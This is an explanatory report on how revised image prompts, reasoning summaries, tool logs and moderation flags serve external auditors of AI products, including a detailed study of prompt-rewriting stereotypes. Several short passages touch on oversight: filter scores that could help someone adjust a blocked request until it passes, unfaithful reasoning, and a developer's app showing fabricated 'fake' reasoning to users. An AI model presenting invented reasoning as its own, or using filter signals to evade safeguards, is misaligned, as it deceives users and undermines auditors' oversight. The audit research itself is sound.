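# Revised prompts, reasoning summaries, tool logs and moderation flags as evidence in external audits of AI products

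## What AI products expose and what an auditor needs to know about it

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a chain of software that includes a language model. Between a user's request and the answer, the product adds instructions the user did not write, selects a model, lets that model reason and call tools, may reword a request for a picture, and checks text and images against safety rules. The provider, the company that runs the product, lets outsiders see records of some of these stages, such as the reworded prompt, a summary of the reasoning, a log of searches, or a notice that a filter blocked something. These records are called intermediate artifacts. Outsiders use them to work out why a product behaved as it did, but the provider chooses which ones to show and in what form.

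Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a standard, a law or an ethical guideline. A company's own staff can conduct one, but people outside the company rarely see the results. Civil society groups, journalists, lawyers, regulators and other third parties conduct external audits. According to Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, these are mostly voluntary investigations of systems already in use. Here, "external auditor" means any researcher, journalist, evaluator or regulator who examines a product without working for its provider. The usual obstacle, Ojewale and colleagues write, is that outsiders cannot see enough of the product to judge it soundly.

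### The product and the model inside it

Much of what the public knows about AI systems comes from testing models through an API (application programming interface), through which programs send requests to a model. Most people instead use the chat website or app, where the provider has added a lot of other software around the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in spring 2026 in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other. Memory was off, and web search was disabled or, for Gemini, discouraged by an instruction. Scores across nine benchmarks averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The widest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with whoever tells the story even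 after the researchers have turned the story round. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better on this test through the API than on the website.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. When they added publicly circulated versions of the providers' hidden instructions, the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4 in the five models they tried. Changing the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words, did not improve accuracy. They could not confirm that the API and the website used the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from a different model rather than the software around it, and an outsider cannot tell whether it does.

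Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, think audits habitually miss these intermediate steps because auditors test either the model by itself or the whole application without looking inside it. In their imaginary example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier from another company labels the combined text a mental health crisis. The model then writes a crisis response, and a formal report follows, even though every component may have worked as its maker intended.

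### Why outputs alone often fail to locate the cause

Anyone who read only that chatbot's reply would probably blame the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a hypothetical case with the same difficulty to show what different investigators can conclude. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have poisoned the model's training data, corrupted a document the assistant consults, or slipped instructions into its input. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be at fault. A regulator who sees only outputs can show that the steering is systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what reached it. The firm holds the logs and can replay the suspect document, which does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. Only the model's developer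 can connect the steering to particular training examples.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failures in systems where several model-driven components share a task. They first examined 184 failures from an earlier collection whose logs held only each component's outputs. In at least 21% of these, a developer could not reliably tell what had gone wrong and where. They then collected 220 failures of their own, with inputs, settings and tool records included, and had an AI system try to identify the component and step at fault. With the full record, it picked the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time, compared with 54% and 17% with outputs only.

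An external auditor would presumably do worse than 17%, because "outputs only" in this experiment still meant the output of every component, which is far more than the final answer that a chat user sees. Records of the intermediate stages help narrow the search, but even with the full record, the step was misidentified in seven cases out of ten.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks a hypothetical chat product for an illustrated summary of today's news. Real products differ in the order of the stages and may repeat some of them.

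The product first places the request beneath a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might, for this request, demand a neutral tone or forbid pictures of living politicians. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an order of precedence in which the model developer's instructions outrank those of the business that built the product, and both outrank the user's. A business that builds on the API can read the instructions it wrote, while the ordinary user sees neither set. The developer's instructions stay private unless the developer publishes them or somebody leaks them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the full text given to a model is usually lost once the request ends unless the serving software logs it.

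A chat user sees a product name, and an API customer sees a more exact identifier, sometimes with a date in it, but neither sees which model variant a request is routed to. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms may send different accounts or requests to different variants without saying so, and generally do not reveal which saved version of a model produced a given answer. A model can also change while its name stays the same, because providers make many updates without announcing them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, raises this problem for any study of a named model.

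The model now generates text to work out which stories count as today's news and how to present them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this text reasoning tokens, and the unedited text is the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI withholds the trace from API customers, who can request a shortened version called a reasoning summary. A developer who asked about this in a forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, found that the company's gpt-oss model was an exception and gave full access. A chat user sees whatever the provider decides to display while the model works.

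A model has to search to find the news, and a good tool log records each tool's name, what the model sent to it, what came back and whether the call succeeded. Providers release parts of this record. The ChatGPT API returns both the pages a web search found and the pages the answer cites, so *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, could compare the two directly. In a chat window, the model may have read sources that the summary does not show.

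For the illustration, the product expands a few words from the user into a fuller description of a scene and sends this revised prompt to the image generator. OpenAI documents that its main model makes the revision automatically and that API customers can read the result in a field named "revised_prompt". OpenAI's *Images* API reference lists the field as optional, so an auditor cannot assume it will be there. Chat users see the revised prompt only if the provider chooses to show it.

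Safety filters may check the request, the revised prompt and the finished picture. They produce moderation flags, which can be labels or scores from a classifier, or notices that the product blocked something. Users typically learn of a filter when it blocks them. If a score falls just below the threshold, they see no sign of the filter, although the provider may have the score. Neumann and Singh note that the result of a moderation check can determine which components run next, so a filter can also redirect a request instead of blocking it.

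Finally, everyone can see the output (a few paragraphs, some links and a picture). It is the only one of these records that every external auditor can count on having.

The provider controls most of this, but it may depend on another company's model. If a newspaper ran the news product on OpenAI's model, the newspaper would be the provider. It could log its own instructions and searches, but it would receive the same reasoning summaries as any other API customer. Neumann and Singh observe that each party in such a chain typically sees and controls only the part it manages, and that often no one sees the whole.

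### Five questions to ask of an artifact

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artifacts for answering concrete audit questions. Verma and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover everything about a system and its maker that makes independent assessment possible. The narrower definition suits intermediate artifacts because it ties their value to a question. For example, a revised prompt is relevant to why everyone in the news picture is a man, but not to why the summary left out a strike.

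An artifact can mislead in several separate ways, so "accurate" needs a more precise meaning. The later sections cover the following five questions for each kind of artifact.

| Property | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Is this what the system actually used or produced? | The revised-prompt field holds one text and the image generator received another. |
| Completeness | Does it record everything relevant at its stage, and does it exist for every relevant request? | The tool log lists six of the nine searches. |
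| Integrity | Has the record stayed unaltered since its creation? | Someone deletes a line from the log after a complaint. |
| Faithfulness | Does the reasoning text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | The reasoning cites a story's importance, but an instruction to favour its publisher decided the matter. |
| Representativeness | Does what the auditor sees match what ordinary users get? | The auditor studies API answers while users read the chat window, which draws on other sources. |

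An artifact can pass four of these tests and fail the fifth. A raw reasoning trace may be authentic, complete and untouched and still give a false account of why the model answered as it did. (Faithfulness applies only to reasoning text; a list of searches has no account to give.)

Failures also need not be random. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers complained that o3, an older reasoning model, sometimes returned no summary when they had requested one. Someone replying on the company's behalf called this "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. An auditor of the news product would therefore have lost summaries for the kind of request under study, which involves a search.

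The API gives auditors fuller records, but ordinary users are on the chat interface, where answers can differ. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that 39.5% of ChatGPT's answers in the chat interface relied on a single type of source, such as product reviews or manufacturers' sites, against 52.3% through the API. For Gemini, the share was 32.5% in the chat interface and 4.2% through the API. The two channels also differed in model configuration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the channel. But because the gaps run in opposite directions, no standard correction would let an auditor treat API records as if they described the chat product.

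### Between black box and white box

Auditors classify their access by how much of the system they can inspect. Black-box access means access to inputs and outputs only. White-box access means access to the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places outside researchers and civil society groups at the black-box end, companies' own teams at the white-box end, and regulators somewhere between the middle and the white-box end. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) stated that external auditors had access only to model outputs. External auditors have since gained slightly more access through revised prompts, reasoning summaries and search records.

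Exposed artifacts fall between output-only access and full access to the model, but they do not form a single scale with them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) represents access as a series of levels: first the output, then the model's numerical scores for possible outputs, then its internal layers one after another. A tool log fits none of these levels. It contains nothing about activations, and even an auditor with all the weights could not learn from them which pages a particular search returned.

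Writers call the middle level of access "grey-box", but the term obscures this difference. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and tool records without the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for limited access to the model's internals, and they allow that black-box evaluators sometimes see the model's chain of thought, roughly the raw reasoning trace. Two "grey-box" audits may therefore have no evidence in common, so a reader needs to know which artifacts the auditor had. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit.

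### Why providers withhold records

Providers limit access to protect trade secrets and privacy, prevent copying and reduce safety risks. Goyal and colleagues report that companies resist access because it could expose confidential business information and personal data. They also report that outsiders have already used ordinary API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data, get round safeguards and "distill" models (train a new model on an existing one's outputs). More detailed access can reveal more. Charnock and colleagues note that a model's probability scores can reveal its size and architecture, and that knowledge of its safety classifiers would help someone evade them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies already withhold details of how they assess chemical and biological threats for fear of assisting misuse.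 These concerns are legitimate, but they apply more to some artifacts than others. Filter scores could help a user adjust a forbidden request until it passes, whereas a competitor would learn very little about building a model from a list of the news sites that a search returned. Charnock and colleagues believe that confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and restricted interfaces can probably contain the risks, but these arrangements only help evaluators whom a company has agreed to admit, not a journalist with an ordinary subscription.

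## Revised prompts in image generators

The revised prompt that some image generators return with the picture is one intermediate artifact that a journalist with an ordinary API account can still read without anyone's permission. If a request for "a lawyer in Finland" produces a man on a snowy street, the image model may associate Finland with snow, or the product may have added snow to the request before the image model received it. The picture alone doesn't show which happened, but the revised prompt can help determine it.

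### How and why products rewrite requests

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published as the company added the image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, describes an early version of the arrangement. The language model GPT-4 handled the conversation with the user. When the user wanted a picture, GPT-4 wrote a new description under instructions from OpenAI, and ChatGPT sent that description to DALL·E 3 in place of the user's wording.

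OpenAI rewrote users' prompts to add detail, because people often type a few vague words and DALL·E 3 followed full descriptions more closely. Rewriting also helped enforce the company's rules by removing the names of public figures and replacing branded objects with generic ones. For example, a request for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" on the same beach. In an early trial, most of the people DALL·E 3 drew were white, young and female, so OpenAI also tuned the rewriting to specify a wider range of people wherever the user had left this open.

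The company acknowledged in the same document that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt", may carry biases of its own and may not suit the user. In one of its examples, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. In another, a scene about tiny potato kings, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman to the potato citizens.

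OpenAI also tested using a second language model to rewrite GPT-4's text before it reached DALL·E 3. On an internal measure of how well the prompts matched the company's guidelines, this extra step raised the score from 64.0 to 75.3 with one model and 77.1 with another. OpenAI launched without it because of trade-offs, including speed. An outsider cannot tell from a single revised prompt whether it went through one rewriting step or two.

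Google built a similar rewriter for its image model Imagen. Its developer page *Use prompt rewriter* gives the example of a request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes, painted in the style of Van Gogh. The rewriter wrote a separate description for each picture, with a tuxedo in one, a black jacket in the other, and different brushwork and lighting. The same request can thus lead to many revised prompts, and an auditor who generates one picture per request sees only one of them.

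### Where the revised prompt appears

Ordinary users usually don't see revised prompts. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) describes them as visible through the APIs but not on the websites. Even API customers may not see them, depending on the model and how the request reaches it.

| Model and route | Does the provider return the revised prompt? | Status |
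|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API | Yes | OpenAI retired the model on 12 May 2026 |
| GPT Image models through the Image API | No | In use |
| GPT Image models through the Responses API | Yes | In use |
| Imagen 3 and 4 through Google's Vertex AI | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Google scheduled the shutdown for as early as 17 August 2026 |

The two middle rows concern the same family of image models. Customers using the Image API send prompts straight to the image model, and OpenAI states that GPT Image models return no revised prompt there. The prompt may still be rewritten. OpenAI's *Create image* reference page lists a "prompt_rewriter" option among features that do not work with one output format, but does not explain it.

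With the Responses API, a language model receives the request, revises it and calls the image model as a tool. In an example from OpenAI, the user requests a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which could mean that either animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, describes both animals as cute and friendly, and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style". If the user had meant the cat to wear the scarf, the revised prompt would show that the mistake was made in the revision.

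Imagen's rewriter is on by default for both short and long prompts, but because of Google's 30-word limit, an auditor always gets the rewritten text for short prompts and never for the long ones that experienced users write. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* directs customers to a different family of image models, so an audit that relies on Imagen's field for the rewritten text needs a new design anyway.

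### What outsiders found first

In spring 2024 the German organisation AlgorithmWatch tested how image generators depicted politicians before the European elections. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports on 8,700 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3. The team wrote four gender-neutral prompts in English and German and inserted the names of German candidates from the main democratic parties. Only DALL·E's API showed a revised prompt. A German sentence about the candidate Hannah Neumann speaking to a crowd became an English one about "a blonde female politician". A seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with staff became a paragraph describing four colleagues at the table with him, each with a different ethnic label.

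The revised prompts suggest that DALL·E had information about these people, though an auditor who saw only the pictures might have concluded that it had none. The prompt "Alexandra Geese is having dinner with staff" does not mention politics, yet the rewriter replaced the name with "an influential European female politician". Kayser-Bril took this as a sign that DALL·E drew on unspecified online sources. The description could equally have come from what the language model had learned in training, and the revised prompt does not show which.

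Developers were meanwhile finding such additions in their own products. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a developer posted a farm scene from a journaling app. The revised prompt made the boy Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black and his younger brother white. The developer said the picture did not show this diversity very well. A revised prompt records what the product requested, which may differ from what the image model drew. ChatGPT had composed the "original" prompt from the developer's childhood stories, so the revised-prompt field covered only the last rewriting. According to *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, another developer added "Do not revise my prompt" and the API ignored it.

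*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) measures how much rewriting affects the result, which the examples above do not. It describes an experiment that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran in December 2023. Participants saw a target image and tried to reproduce it as closely as possible over at least ten prompts. Each used one of three systems without knowing which: DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with their prompts taken verbatim, or DALL·E 3 with their prompts automatically rewritten. The final sample had 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts. The main result, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, was that rewriting removed nearly 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2.

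The task put the rewriter at a disadvantage because participants had an exact picture in front of them, so any detail it added was likely to be wrong. Someone with only a vague idea might welcome the added detail. But the assignment was random and the image model was the same with and without rewriting, so the experiment is good evidence that rewriting changes what people get from a commercial image generator.

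Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, checked whether DALL·E 3's revised prompts added the word "traditional". For each combination of 206 nationalities and five everyday activities, such as jogging and drinking coffee, Alsudais generated one picture with DALL·E 3 and one with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 2,060 in all. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the pictures, including some that showed them playing football. None of the original prompts contained the word "traditional", but it appeared in 50.3% of DALL·E 3's revised prompts for pictures with traditional clothes and in 16.6% of its revised prompts for other pictures.

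The association is strong, but its cause is unclear. The image model may already draw people from some countries in robes, with or without the word "traditional" in the prompt, and a rewriter trained on similar material might add the word for the same countries. About half of the pictures with traditional clothes came from revised prompts without the word, though some of those prompts may have named a garment instead.

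### Measuring what the rewriter adds

Urman and colleagues tried to separate the rewriter's contribution from the image model's. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room" and "a family". The prompts were spread evenly over 14 areas, including housing, politics and holidays. They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language people use there, for example "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They used 31 pairings of language and place, covering 15 languages, which produced 8,680 prompts. The 280 originals without a place brought the total to 8,960.

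They sent all the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, to Imagen 4 in March 2026 and to GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and kept one image and one revised prompt for each. Blocked requests returned neither, so 152 prompts are missing from the DALL·E 3 sample, many of them about politics in non-Western countries.

Their first score, for markedness, captures how far the revised prompt for a place departs from the revised prompt for the same subject with no place given. A language-processing model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

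$$\mathrm{CMS}(p,m,c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\ e(p,m,c)\big)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *m* the system, *c* the place and language, and *e* the embedding of the revised prompt; ∅ means no place. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the revised prompt for "a living room" had the embedding (1, 0). An American version with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine of 0.8 and a score of 0.2, while a Finnish version with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine of 0.6 and a score of 0.4. The researchers average these scores over all prompts for each place.

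A high score is not a fault in itself, as Urman and colleagues point out, since a living room in Cairo ought to differ from one in Ohio. They therefore added a second score, for flattening, which rises when the rewriter uses the same few local words whatever the subject. They list the words that the rewriter inserted for each place, leaving out place names and filler, and weight each word by how often it turns up for that place and how seldom for others. The score combines two fractions:

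$$\mathrm{Prevalence} = \frac{\text{inserted words with a weight in the system's top quarter}}{\text{all different inserted words}}$$

$$\mathrm{Spread} = \frac{\text{prompts with at least one of the ten highest-weighted words}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{\mathrm{Prevalence} + \mathrm{Spread}}{2}$$

Say the rewriter inserts 500 different words for a place, and 90 of them are distinctive. Prevalence is 90/500, or 0.18. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.90 and the flattening score is 0.54.

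The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3. Urman and colleagues interpret this to mean that the rewriters treat America as the default. Language may explain part of the gap, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts that named no place, while the Finnish ones had to be translated. Language probably does not explain the whole gap, since Germany had the next lowest markedness after the two English-speaking countries.

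Finland and Switzerland had the highest flattening scores. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image with Swedish prompts, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages and all three systems. For Finland, the rewriters added "snow", "pine", "northern" and "birch", even to prompts about advertising or family life. For Switzerland, they added "alps", "chalet", "chocolate" and "fondue". The request for a Finnish lawyer came back with "snow-dusted buildings", a briefcase and a Finnish flag motif. Words for the United States included "suburban", "skyscraper" and "baseball", but its flattening score was among the lowest because the rewriters did not add such words to prompts on every topic.

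Switzerland's markedness was only moderate, so the two scores do measure different things. However, the flattening score is an ordinary average of prevalence and spread, which does not penalise an imbalance between them. Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both to be high, and that they chose the ordinary average because it penalises imbalance. Finland and Switzerland score high almost entirely because of spread. Their top ten words reached 77% to 96% of prompts, but only 15% to 22% of the inserted words were distinctive. The ordinary average ranks the example above ahead of a place with a prevalence of 0.35 and a spread of 0.55, by 0.54 to 0.45. A geometric mean (the square root of the product), which does penalise imbalance, reverses the order, 0.40 to 0.44.

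The researchers found that the ranking stayed broadly similar when they changed the threshold for distinctive words and the number of top words, but they did not report a check on the averaging. These problems do not undermine the finding that snow appears in nearly every Finnish prompt, but they do mean that spread is the figure to look at and that the ranking of countries by flattening deserves less trust than the word lists.

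### Testing the text on other image models

To compare the pictures with the prompts, Urman and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every picture, then analysed the words in the descriptions. Markedness in the prompts correlated with markedness in the pictures, weakly for DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.28) and more strongly for Imagen (0.50). Like the association with "traditional", these correlations may not be due to the revisions, since the image models could have produced the same clichés without them.

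To find where the clichés came from, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. They took English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and gave both the original prompts and the versions revised by GPT-Image's rewriter to SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, two image models that anyone can download and run without a rewriter. All other settings stayed the same. A cliché that appeared with both versions came from the image model, while one that appeared only with the revised version came from the revised text.

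The table gives the median markedness of the pictures.

| Place | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, revised prompt | Flux, original prompt | Flux, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.601 | 0.647 | 0.529 | 0.627 |
| United Kingdom | 0.647 | 0.708 | 0.588 | 0.698 |
| Australia | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.583 | 0.660 |
| India | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.692 | 0.743 |

Revised prompts raised markedness in every case, and only the change for India in SDXL was small enough to be chance. The individual words make the effect easier to picture. With Flux, the share of British pictures whose description contained the word "union", as in Union Jack, went from 11.7% to 40.1%. Rain went from none to 8.8%. Desert went from none to 14.3% of the Australian pictures. (The Australian list also contains "opus", which is presumably the Sydney Opera House after the software had reduced "opera" to its Latin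 singular.)

The pictures of India had less room to change, because the open models already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts. The revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. With Flux, the United States showed the largest typical rise of the four countries, which complicates the idea that rewriting mainly exaggerates other cultures. The United States may be close to the rewriter's default, but the revised prompts still made its pictures more suburban.

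Average flattening also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. Some individual scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions. The appendix describes the score in this part of the study as prevalence plus spread, so these figures are presumably sums and shouldn't be compared with the 0.55 for Finland. The percentage increases, such as 52% for the United Kingdom in Flux, are the same whether the scores are sums or averages.

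The four countries in the ablation were all English-speaking, while the countries with the most flattened images were not. During peer review, Urman and colleagues added a test on Switzerland to partly address this limitation. They generated images from prompts in German, French and Italian, from English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and from revised versions of those English prompts. Revising the English prompts introduced "lederhosen" and "fondue", while words such as "billboard" and "stovetop" distinguished the translated prompts.

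They also report that the revised prompts produced pictures far from those for plain English prompts, with a median distance of 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in Flux. This is weaker evidence than the wording of the revised prompts, because the comparison pictures came from short, unrevised prompts, and any added detail, cultural or not, could have increased the distance. A better comparison would have used revised prompts with the local clichés removed but the same length and style.

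### From the open models back to the product

The ablation shows that the text OpenAI returned can cause stereotyped pictures in SDXL and Flux. Urman and colleagues also call the rewriting layer a causal source of stereotyping in the commercial systems. That conclusion follows only if the commercial image model received the text in the revised-prompt field and no other input that changed the result, and if it responds to that text roughly as the open models do.

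OpenAI defines the field as the revised prompt "used to generate the image". An outsider cannot verify this, and even if it is true, there could be other inputs. The product could send the user's original words along with the revised ones, or add standing instructions that appear in neither. This is plausible because OpenAI had tested a second rewriting step in 2023. In a current guide, OpenAI also describes a "complexity" setting that controls how much its newest image models plan before they render, so there is further processing after the revised prompt. Hidden instructions to avoid national clichés would make the exposed text look more harmful than it was in the product, while hidden instructions to emphasise local colour would make it look less harmful.

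How the commercial image model responds to a revised prompt is also uncertain. For GPT-Image, only 33% of the words most distinctive of a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in that country's revised prompts, against 44% for DALL·E 3 and 46% for Imagen. The comparison misses some matches because it used only the top 20 words from the pictures and the top 20 from the prompts. But the overlap is low enough that GPT-Image could easily have added its own associations, as the open models did for India.

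The researchers preferred GPT-Image for the ablation because it let them choose the language model that revised the prompts, so they could be certain which model had done it. They chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, put "Generate an image of this:" in front of every prompt, and requested low-quality images to save money. Their revised prompts may therefore differ from those behind the images that ChatGPT users received.

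A direct test would keep the commercial image model and switch off its rewriter, as the Berkeley researchers did with DALL·E 3, although they measured how closely people could copy a picture, not stereotypes. Urman and colleagues describe Imagen's rewriting as outside their control, but Google documents a setting that turns it off on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. An auditor with access to that setting could have used Imagen to generate images of a Finnish lawyer from the same prompt with and without rewriting. If snow had appeared only with rewriting on, that would have been much better evidence about the product than snow in Flux images, and the test would not have depended on the exposed text being complete.

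Urman and colleagues concede several of these limits. They say their causal claim is fully rigorous only for the four English-speaking countries and a single rewriter. A model with its own biases described the pictures, and they checked its descriptions only informally, on 150 examples. The 31 pairings leave out much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. All three systems belong to OpenAI or Google, because xAI stopped returning revised prompts before the researchers could collect them. They also decline to say what a fair picture of Finland would contain, because they think Finns should decide that.

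The case for auditing the whole system survives these objections. An audit of finished pictures can show that a product stereotypes Finland but not what needs repair, and an audit of the image model alone would miss the sentence about snow in the revised prompt. If the rewriter supplies the cliché, retraining the image model to follow its instructions more faithfully could make the stereotyping worse. Even without proof that the revised prompt was the only input, it gives the provider a reason to try a specific, easy change to the rewriter's instructions and see whether the snow goes away.

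Outsiders can no longer repeat the audit on the same products. OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 in May and scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 to shut down on 1 December 2026, and Imagen's scheduled shutdown date passed before the study appeared. Urman and colleagues have released their prompts, the revised versions and their code, so others can recheck the scores or try the texts on another open model.

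## Reasoning summaries and the reasoning behind them

An image model generates its image from the revised prompt, so a correctly reported revised prompt shows an auditor the input that the model used. The provider sends a reasoning summary to the customer but never feeds it back into the model. An auditor can learn from the summary why a product gave an answer only if the raw reasoning trace reflects the numerical computation that led to the answer, and the summary keeps that information.

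Information can drop out at either step, and an auditor can't tell which from the summary alone. Suppose the summary of the news product's reasoning contains nothing about an instruction to favour one publisher. The model may never have written about the instruction, or the summariser may have left it out. Fixing the first problem would require training the model differently, while the provider could fix the second quickly by replacing the summariser.

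### How providers make summaries

Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the fullest account of how summaries are made. According to its developer guide, *Thinking*, a different model from the one the customer called writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas and that withholding the full text prevents misuse. No setting returns the raw trace. Several recent Claude models may refuse if a customer asks them to put their internal reasoning in the answer instead.

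Anthropic also notes that summaries from its older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, are more detailed at the beginning than later on. A consideration that appeared early in the reasoning was therefore probably more likely to reach the customer than one that appeared just before the answer. *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service AWS, which also offers Claude, adds that the prompt for the summarising model may change. An auditor who repeated a test after six months could get different summaries from the same reasoning model without finding out why.

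OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists summariser settings called "concise" and "detailed", plus "auto", which selects the most detailed one a model supports. The API returns a summary only if the customer requests one. For the newest models, the customer's organisation may first have to verify its identity, which could be awkward for a journalist investigating the company. In OpenAI's own example, a customer asks for the capital of France, and the summary describes, in the first person, considering a mention of the city's charm before deciding on a short answer. A reader who didn't know about the summariser could easily mistake this for the raw trace. Google similarly describes the "thought summaries" from its Gemini models as summarised versions of the raw thoughts.

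*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what the main providers exposed in March 2026. In the table, the API entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come from those companies' later documentation, and all other entries come from the survey.

| Provider | Through the API | In the chat interface | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary, if the customer requests it | Summary | GPT-5.5 (API), GPT-5 (chat) |
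| Anthropic | Summary; newer models return it only on request | Summary | Models up to Claude Fable 5.2 (API), Claude Opus 4 (chat) |
| Google | Summary | Summary | Gemini 2.5 and 3 series (API), Gemini 3 (chat) |
| xAI | Nothing | Summary | Grok 3 and 4 |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Qwen | Raw trace | Raw trace | Qwen3 and 3.5 |

The last three rows may be out of date. DeepSeek, for one, has since released its V4 models. Chen and colleagues also list Anthropic's API as returning raw reasoning from Claude Opus 4, but *extended thinking*, an older version of Anthropic's guide, states that Claude 4 models return a summary and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued to return the full text. The mistake is easy to make because the summary arrives in a field called "thinking". An auditor who made it would present a second model's paraphrase as Claude's own reasoning.

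Outsiders can sometimes read a model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. DeepSeek and Qwen publish model weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run those models and read everything they generate, although the output may differ from that of the chat product. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on private arrangements, like those under which METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, received raw traces.

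### Summaries that come back empty

Customers who request a summary don't always get one. The developer who started the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* found no summary in more than 90% of responses from OpenAI's o3. Another developer got summaries about a quarter of the time, and a third developer reported a single response with twelve empty summaries. An OpenAI representative attributed the gaps to a change in the model's behaviour, which showed most in long conversations and before tool calls, and said the company had reversed the change. Two customers replied that the problem persisted, and one of them also saw it with GPT-5.

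One developer in the thread filled the blanks by having another language model write "fake" reasoning to show users. An outside auditor of the app would have found a fluent explanation that had no connection to the model's actual reasoning.

The fault came back in another form with later models. In the thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a forum member reproduced empty summaries from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini when the request specified "concise", while the other two settings still worked. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* describes a similar problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which stopped returning summaries for requests that had produced them before, though they still seemed to arrive when the program streamed the response piece by piece.

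Other blanks are deliberate. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese edition of its developer guide, warns that summaries may be missing when a request is too simple to need much reasoning, when the customer has turned summaries off, and for some content such as images. Anthropic's newer models leave the field empty by default. Anthropic may also redact part of the reasoning for safety and return an unreadable block in its place. If a customer's program changes the reasoning setting partway through an exchange that involves tools, the API switches reasoning off for that request without reporting an error.

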